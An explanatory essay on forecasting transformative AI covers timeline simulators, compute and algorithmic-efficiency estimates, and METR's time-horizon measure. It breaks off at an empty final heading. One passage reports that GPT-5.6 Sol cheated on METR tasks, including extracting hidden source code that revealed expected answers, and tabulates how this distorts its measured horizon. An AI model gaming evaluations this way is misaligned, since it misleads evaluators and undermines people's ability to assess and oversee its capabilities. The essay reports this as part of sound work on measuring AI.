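# Simulated timelines and dashboards as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive

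## What simulated timelines and AI dashboards are

A simulated timeline is a path of AI progress that a computer program calculates step by step from stated inputs and equations. Forecasters use the date when the path crosses a chosen milestone to estimate when AI will change the economy, or the pace of research, on the scale of the industrial revolution. An AI dashboard is a page that displays similar inputs side by side, such as the computing power behind the largest AI systems or their test scores. Some dashboards condense these into one score, clock or countdown. The inputs to both are indicators, which are public quantities measured repeatedly.

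The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulator that anyone can run in a web browser. The project is a forecasting group whose executive director is Daniel Kokotajlo, and it invites visitors who disagree with its guesses to enter their own. One setting concerns the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A slider sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the one before (superexponential growth) or the same effort (exponential growth). When Kokotajlo ran the simulator with superexponential growth, which he prefers, it gave 2029 for the arrival of an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. With exponential growth and no other changes, it gave 2034. When he kept exponential growth but used the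 faster doubling time of recent AI systems, about four months, it gave 2030.

Only an assumption changed between these runs, so on its face the 2034 date is information about the equations, not the world. If the equations hold, and if some thirty other numbers are right, dropping that assumption delays the date by five years. The modellers acknowledge that only some of those numbers rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They argue that every forecaster weighs the same considerations somehow, and that a program does it in the open, where others can find the mistake. This is a good reason to publish a model, but whether it is also a reason to believe the date depends on what the date refers to and where the numbers came from.

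### What is supposed to arrive

Most of these tools are meant to provide evidence about transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a longer definition, which AI could meet in any one of several ways. It could perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, in 2016, at a cost close to that of human workers. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself. The definition is based on effects, so a system that lacked many human abilities could still qualify by being very good at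 one important science.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people take "transformative AI" to mean something smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. On these measures, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death or the two world wars. Even when readers understand the scale, the term remains imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in use and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

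A program cannot check whether a change is "comparable to the industrial revolution", so each modeller substitutes a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Thomas Kwa wrote a smaller model for METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. His milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research and development, as described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). By November the AI Futures Project had moved from coding to research, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used a much less demanding milestone in *I underestimated AI capabilities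 (again)* (2026), where she revisited her forecast of a result on METR's software tests.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | AI Futures Project, April 2026 |
| 99% automation of AI research | AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development | 2032 (median) | METR, February 2026 |
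| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Benchmark threshold | The best AI system completes half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours | End of 2026 (median reading) | Cotra, forecast of January 2026 |

Averaging these dates or reading them as a sequence would be a mistake. By the AI Futures Project's definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, yet the harder milestone has the earlier date in the table. This is because its forecast was made seven months later, and the forecasters had changed their minds in between.

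None of the rows is transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense either. An Automated Coder replaces one profession inside one company, and automation would still have to spread to the rest of the economy. METR's note calls its model's outcome in 2035, with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher, clearly transformative. But that is the output of AI research only. Kwa left the wider economy out of the model, so the simulation doesn't show that the outcome would be transformative, though he may well be right that it would be.

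Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that make every human occupation fully automatable. One would expect both to arrive at about the same time.

Forecasts also differ in the conditions attached to them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Readers who expect such a slowdown have to add the delay themselves. When two forecasts share a milestone and a condition, a difference between them is a real disagreement. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures Project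 calls it "likely".

### Four kinds of tool

Causal simulations model the forces thought to produce progress and how they affect one another. In GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, investment pays for computation, computation yields more capable AI, AI takes over human tasks, and the extra output funds further investment.

Fitted curves extend a trend without modeling the forces behind it. In January 2026 the best system on METR's tests had a time horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Cotra extended this trend to somewhat under 20 hours by December, then raised her guess to 24 hours because the recent pace looked faster.

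Composite indices and clocks combine several indicators into one reading. The AI Futures Project keeps such a score for the month-by-month scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In August 2026, the project estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which metrics are included and how they are combined. A countdown clock converts such a score into time remaining.

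The last kind displays other people's forecasts and contains no theory of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs prominent public predictions and grades them. In September 2026, it listed one hit among five settled predictions.

These kinds mix in practice. The AI Futures Model is a causal simulation, but its first version used a fitted curve, METR's time-horizon trend, to set how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder.

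### From indicator to date

Whatever its kind, a tool that yields a date goes from an indicator, through an assumption and a calculation, to the date. The shortest full example is a three-number model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 beside its large one. The indicator is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 for that month. He assumed that uplift minus one (an uplift of 1 being no help at all) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The calculation is then

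months to go = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

which is 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, and the date is May 2028.

A doubling time of five months means that uplift minus one grows fourfold in ten months and eightfold in fifteen. Because growth is this fast, raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. The starting uplift matters a good deal more. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study measured as little as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound. The formula puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in September 2027 if the starting uplift is 4, and in the spring of 2030 if it is 1.04.

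One run gives one date. To show their uncertainty, modellers run the program many times with numbers drawn at random from stated ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and sort the results. Suppose five runs give 2028, 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2060. The median is the middle date, 2031, with half of the remaining runs earlier and half later. The 10th percentile is the date by which one run in ten has reached the milestone. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the builders of the AI Futures Model, gave his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, after moving the program's median more than a year later to allow for mistakes he did not know about. His median, the 50th percentile, is five years after his 10th percentile and more than fifty years before his 90th. In a distribution this lopsided, the most likely year falls before the median, and readers who confuse the two will think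 the forecast is earlier than it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were later.

New measurements can change a model's forecast date, just as moving a slider can. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets the public change the settings of Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the economist's version of this exercise. With Davidson's original settings, it gave 2040 for human-level AI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Readers should distinguish this revision from Kokotajlo's change of slider because it was based on measurements, even though the model processes both changes in the same way.

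### When a date is evidence

We can draw this distinction with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Imagine a dashboard that would read "ahead of schedule" in 60% of the cases where transformative AI arrives by 2035, and in 20% of the cases where it does not. The ratio is 3, so the reading favours arrival by 2035. If the dashboard would read "ahead of schedule" in 60% of cases either way, the ratio is 1 and the reading is not evidence for or against arrival by then. Turning a ratio into a revised probability takes a separate calculation. For a simulated date, the ratio depends on whether the inputs are well measured, whether the calculation follows the real causes, and whether the output could have been different.

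The dates are more precise than the measurements behind them justify. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 rests mainly on a METR report of November 2026, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

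An indicator can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons projected from test scores with what OpenAI and Google found in their own daily work. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and nine minutes at Google. The projections were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and an in-house expert may be up to ten times quicker. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

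A fitted curve leaves out the causes of a trend, so it works for as long as those causes keep driving the trend at the same rate. A simulation models the causes explicitly, which can introduce errors. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, its date for a closely related coding milestone moved three to five years later. The group attributes this mainly to better equations and much less to new evidence. The old equations had left out, among other things, how software research gets harder as it advances. Epoch AI is more cautious about its own model, GATE. It recommends GATE for studying the general shape of automation, but calls the quantitative predictions much less reliable and does not adopt them as its forecasts.

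Readers can easily overlook whether a dashboard's output could have been different. Gourley's *technology future index* offers a dashboard on which visitors set sliders to match their own opinions about the speed of technology and see how the projected future changes. An optimist will get an optimistic chart whatever the world is like, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Serious models can develop the same problem. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made three separate estimates of when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue. The dates nearly agreed, and Kokotajlo grew somewhat more confident. The project concedes in a footnote that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his. Kwa took his numbers largely from other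 timelines models and from asking around. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. If he is right, another model that predicts 2032 provides little new information.

Unlike most dashboards, the AI Futures Model has made a public forecast that could be shown to be wrong. In August, its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7, said this was unexpected under their model, and looked for what had gone wrong. But whether the finding favors a rival model depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares that 4% with the probability the rival would have given to the same finding. If the rival's probability was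 also 4%, the finding gives no reason to prefer it.

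## Compute and algorithmic efficiency as inputs

Nearly every causal simulation of AI progress starts from compute, the amount of arithmetic used to build an AI system. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. The compute figures in these simulations are usually outsiders' estimates, because the companies that build the leading systems now rarely publish how much they used. Even so, compute looks like the most concrete of the inputs, since chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy and power.

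### Estimating a training run from outside

The unit is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication. If a developer has disclosed its hardware, the estimator multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that 30–50% is typical for large runs, because chips lose time to memory and network delays. The guide uses the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, for which OpenAI reported the equivalent of about 2,500 days of work on one V100 chip. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second in the number format that Epoch AI assumed. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training compute comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% it would be 1.35 × 10²².

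Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly when the developer has published the design. The rule of thumb is 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process an example and the four more needed to learn from the result.

If neither a system's hardware nor its design is public, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to systems whose compute is known. These estimates assume that compute predicts scores, so Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them when studying whether compute predicts scores.

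Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three classes, with 90% confidence bands of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest class, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is more than two years.

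Newer training methods make utilisation harder to estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15–35% for the main training stage at two Chinese companies and much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. As companies spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, it becomes harder to infer the amount of arithmetic done from the number of chips.

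### How fast the largest runs have grown

These errors affect growth rates less than they affect individual estimates. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the growth rate would still be correct. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x.

That interval is narrow, but the estimate also depends on which models one counts. Compute for models that were among the ten largest when they came out grew 5.3x a year. Growth in this group slowed around 2018 to 4.2x a year, or to 3.3x if one includes two versions of the game-playing system AlphaGo that used most of their compute on simulated games. Compute for language models grew 9.5x a year from 2017, but much of that was catching up with other kinds of AI, and for the largest language models it has grown about 5x a year since mid-2020.

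Epoch AI checked its growth rates for training compute by projecting forward from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4. Growth of 4x a year gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 5x gave 3 × 10²⁵, compared with Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. This is a weak test because GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the growth rate. A forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 could have chosen rates from 3x to 7x a year, which give a roughly tenfold range for GPT-4 that includes Epoch's estimate.

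Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, growth at 6x a year yields almost eight times as much compute as growth at 4x.

### What outsiders know about 2026 models

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have probably happened since. OpenAI's launch post for its flagship model that month, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no compute figure, chip count or training time. European law requires OpenAI to disclose the size of its training data, but only as a range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* gives the open-ended range "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text (a token is a word or part of one).

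One published hardware figure comes from Nvidia's chief executive, who said Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Suppose the run lasted two to six months at 30–50% utilisation, on either H100 chips or the newer Blackwell chips, which are 2.5 times as fast by the figures in *Slowdown After 2028*. Astra's training would then have used between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or from a third of Grok 4's compute to nearly four times as much.

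Researchers have responded by estimating the compute of whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind's 2025 supply at the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100 chips. Estimating a single model's compute from its company's total also requires guessing what share of the chips went into the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to running experiments, generating training data, and training models that were never released.

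A simulation that needs a training-compute figure for the newest closed models has to extrapolate the old trend, so its results no longer reflect any change in that trend.

### When less compute made a better model

Even a perfectly accurate figure for training compute would reveal less about a model's capabilities than it did a few years ago. OpenAI used to multiply training compute by about 100 with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

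The explanation is how developers split compute between pre-training, which teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training, which refines it with practice and feedback. They used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use post-training much more effectively by teaching models to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

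Some commentators concluded that scaling had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested this with eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, which should have differed little except in size and compute. He extrapolated from their results and found that GPT-4.5 performed as well as expected or better. More pre-training was still improving models as much as it had before, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve them.

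I think these two findings are compatible, because compute predicts capability well among models built to the same recipe and poorly when the recipe changes. This matters for any dashboard that displays the largest training run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest runs were growing about 5x a year, or about 56x in total. Yet Epoch AI notes that most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

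Epoch AI expected the gap to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the budget. Epoch expected that total compute would then have to rise again, and that "GPT-6" would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI did not disclose enough at Astra's launch to show whether that prediction was right.

### Effective compute

Modellers deal with changing recipes by multiplying the two sources of progress together:

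E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

C is physical compute, and S is algorithmic efficiency, with S set to 1 in a base year. Their product, E, is effective compute. If S has reached 3, developers can get the base-year result with a third of the computation. Kwa's model for METR uses this product, and the AI Futures Project describes the same step in the older economic models. In GATE, too, Epoch AI makes physical computation and better algorithms the only drivers of AI capability.

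Researchers can't count algorithmic efficiency directly, as they can chips, so they infer it from how much less compute later models needed to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's work on language models from 2012 to 2023 gives a low estimate of about 3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the rate at 16x to 60x a year for models that catch up with a capability level another developer has already reached.

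Part of the disagreement comes from the dates the estimates cover. The 3x estimate ends in the first half of 2023, well before the reasoning methods used in GPT-5. If those methods cut the compute needed for pre-training tenfold, the estimate misses one of the largest gains on record.

The 6x estimate covers later models, at the price of a strong assumption. Its method places every model and every benchmark on one scale:

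score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (no longer physical compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With all models on one scale, researchers can compare how much compute an older and a newer model needed to reach the same C. This method works only to the extent that a single number can describe a model, so a system trained heavily on coding and little else will fit badly.

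Catch-up rates are higher because followers can train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or pay people to label better data, and both reduce the compute they need. Distillation does little for the leading company, which has no stronger model to train on. A simulation of the frontier that uses a 60x catch-up rate therefore gives the leader savings that depend on another company having already built a stronger model.

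Catch-up estimates also depend on which model reached a capability level first. If that model used compute wastefully, the next one makes progress look much faster than it was. The 60x post acknowledges that Grok 3 distorts some of its results in this way, and favours the median because one outlier barely changes it. The post also reports steep gains at capability levels where no such model appears, and says its estimate is probably biased downwards because it excludes closed models, whose compute is not public.

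I am less sure that the comparisons isolate progress over time. A commenter who worked on another paper about algorithmic progress notes, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that DeepMind's Gopher matched the later models Pythia and Cerebras-GPT on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The Gopher paper described no algorithm that obviously explained the difference. If one developer can be ten times more efficient than another for unexplained reasons, a yearly rate drawn from a handful of models may largely reflect who built them. The commenter says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the comment, with heavy revision, so the tenfold figure deserves an independent check.

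### From growth rates to years

If both growth rates stay constant, the waiting time is

years = log(rise needed) ÷ log(compute growth × efficiency growth)

If compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. A millionfold rise then takes about 5.1 years (6 ÷ 1.18, the base-10 logarithms of a million and 15). If efficiency grows 16x a year instead, the rise takes about 3.2 years. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with the slower compute growth that Kwa assumes.

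| Efficiency growth per year | Years, if compute grows 5x | Years, if compute grows 2.6x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (none) | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| 3x | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 6x | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 16x | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 60x | 2.4 | 2.7 |

How much these differences change the forecast date depends on how the modeller set the required increase in effective compute. Older models set it independently of past progress, often from estimates of how much computation the human brain does, so a higher efficiency rate brings the date forward by the full amount. Other models infer it from past progress, which cancels much of the difference. Suppose AI's time horizon doubled three times in a year. Three more doublings would need another 15x increase in effective compute if it grew 15x that year, or another 80x if it grew 80x. In both cases they would take one more year, provided that growth continues at the same rate.

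The estimates diverge again when compute growth slows. At 3x efficiency growth, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale), but at 16x it accounts for only 37%. A reader who expects rapid algorithmic progress therefore has less reason to worry about chip shortages.

### Whose compute, and for how long

Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, about half the 5x a year that Epoch AI gives for training runs. By January 2029, compute would be 18 times its January 2026 level at Kwa's rate and 125 times at Epoch AI's. METR's note can describe the 2.6x as consistent with Epoch AI's near-term estimates because Epoch AI publishes several series. According to the headlines in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Spending on compute has been growing 4x a year at Anthropic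 and 3x at OpenAI.

A single training run can grow faster than the world's supply of chips if a company gives it a larger share of those chips or runs it for longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the past growth in training compute to using more chips per run, and longer runs contributed as well. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also relied on a growing share of chips. It projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40x by December 2027, with only about 10x of that from growth in the global stock and much of the rest from leading companies tripling their share.

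AI companies cannot indefinitely increase their compute by taking a larger share of the world's total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew 5x a year while the world's grew 2.6x, they would have all of it in about two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that growth at the top companies would then depend on total chip production, which would have to speed up when yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* makes a similar argument about the length of training runs, with a year as a soft upper limit.

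For a model of the next two years, 5x is a reasonable growth figure for the compute used in the largest training run, though it is hard to confirm because recent estimates are scarce. For the 2030s, a figure closer to the growth of total compute supply is safer. Kwa uses one compute series both for training the best AI and for running research experiments, and its use for experiments is another reason to prefer a figure for total supply.

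How soon the slowdown comes depends on chips, power and money. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delays inside a very large computation). They concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the training compute of Grok 4. Growth of 5x a year would close that gap in under four years, and growth of 2.6x a year would take a little over six. Feasible here means that physical limits would allow such runs, but they would still need funding. An August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

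Construction may be a nearer limit on compute growth. Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2, the record holder, until the second half of 2027, after which it expects a return to trend. Other projections put the lasting slowdown later. *Slowdown After 2028* puts growth in the speed of frontier training systems at about 3.55x a year from 2022 to 2026. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the model projected for 2031 uses only 11 times the pre-training compute of the one for 2028, or 2.2x a year. Kwa's path slows even more in the long run, with growth falling from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058.

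Suppose compute grows 5x a year for three years and 2.2x a year after that. If efficiency grows 3x a year, the millionfold rise takes 6.0 years instead of 5.1. If efficiency grows 16x a year, the delay is about two weeks, because the rise is almost complete before the slowdown begins.

That calculation probably understates the delay because it holds efficiency growth constant while compute growth slows. Companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which use much of the research compute left over from final training runs. Kwa's equations make efficiency growth depend partly on compute, so a chip shortage slows both factors of effective compute.

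## Capability scores and the curve drawn through them

Effective compute measures what goes into AI systems, so forecasters who project it still need to know what those systems will be able to do. Most test scores are a poor guide because they stop at 100%. Much of the appeal of METR's time horizon is that it measures task length, which has no upper limit. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes and disputes this assessment in *Against the METR graph*, and thinks the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

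### From task times to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and keeps a running chart of results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR starts with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It pays skilled people to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. An AI agent (a model with tools, left to work through many steps) then attempts each task six times.

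Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures, with human time on a logarithmic scale. The curve amounts to this:

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the odds of success are 1 to 1), and k is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 16 hours and k is 1. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of H, or 4 hours. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because they would depend on a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could swing the result.

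A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the length of time the AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

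### How firm the horizons are

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the 50% horizons behind METR's famous chart, which rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. METR finds a system's horizon by giving it both tasks it can do and tasks it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

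In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its task suite, adding longer tasks and dropping flawed ones. The revision raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to more than three hours, though the model had not changed. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

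With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, the difficulty was cheating. METR (2026) detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's 50% horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
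| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work, because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge Sol, but a forecaster can't count the judgement as new evidence for the trend, because it already relies on the trend.

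An error in the time horizons affects a forecast less if it doesn't change how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by re-estimating how long the tasks take humans. METR averages the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than they should.

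The logistic fit also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In the new fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This easy stretch does not explain the recent acceleration, because the best systems crossed most of it between GPT-4 and o1, when horizons doubled about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, on harder ground, horizons doubled in less than three and a half months, or in just under five if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval. If Fithian is right, the acceleration was larger than it appears on METR's chart.

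The size of the speed-up depends on the starting date. Poleg, a writer who tracks METR's results, fits doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. METR's figure in January 2026 for systems released since 2024 was 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January revision, expects a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent pace to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which companies could expand cheaply while it used little of their compute. A commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their old slope after OpenAI's o3. Later results count against this, since the best 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to about 3.1 hours in May 2026, doubling about every four months, though METR changed its tasks in between.

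Witkin objects that a computer marks every METR task, that no task involves working with anyone else, and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR itself lists these differences from real work. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. Companies' records of their own work can help check METR's results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. If these rates lie on a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon in October was a little over two hours, far below the figures on METR's chart, but it had doubled every two and a half to four and a half months. Naam, who looked at 80% success between June and October, found much slower growth than METR's trend implies. Both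 findings can be true if the agents have improved mainly on tasks they used to fail, and less in reliability.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title is a fair description of the year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. This is a serious gap for a forecast of automated AI research, since researchers have to decide what is worth testing.

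### Reading off a date

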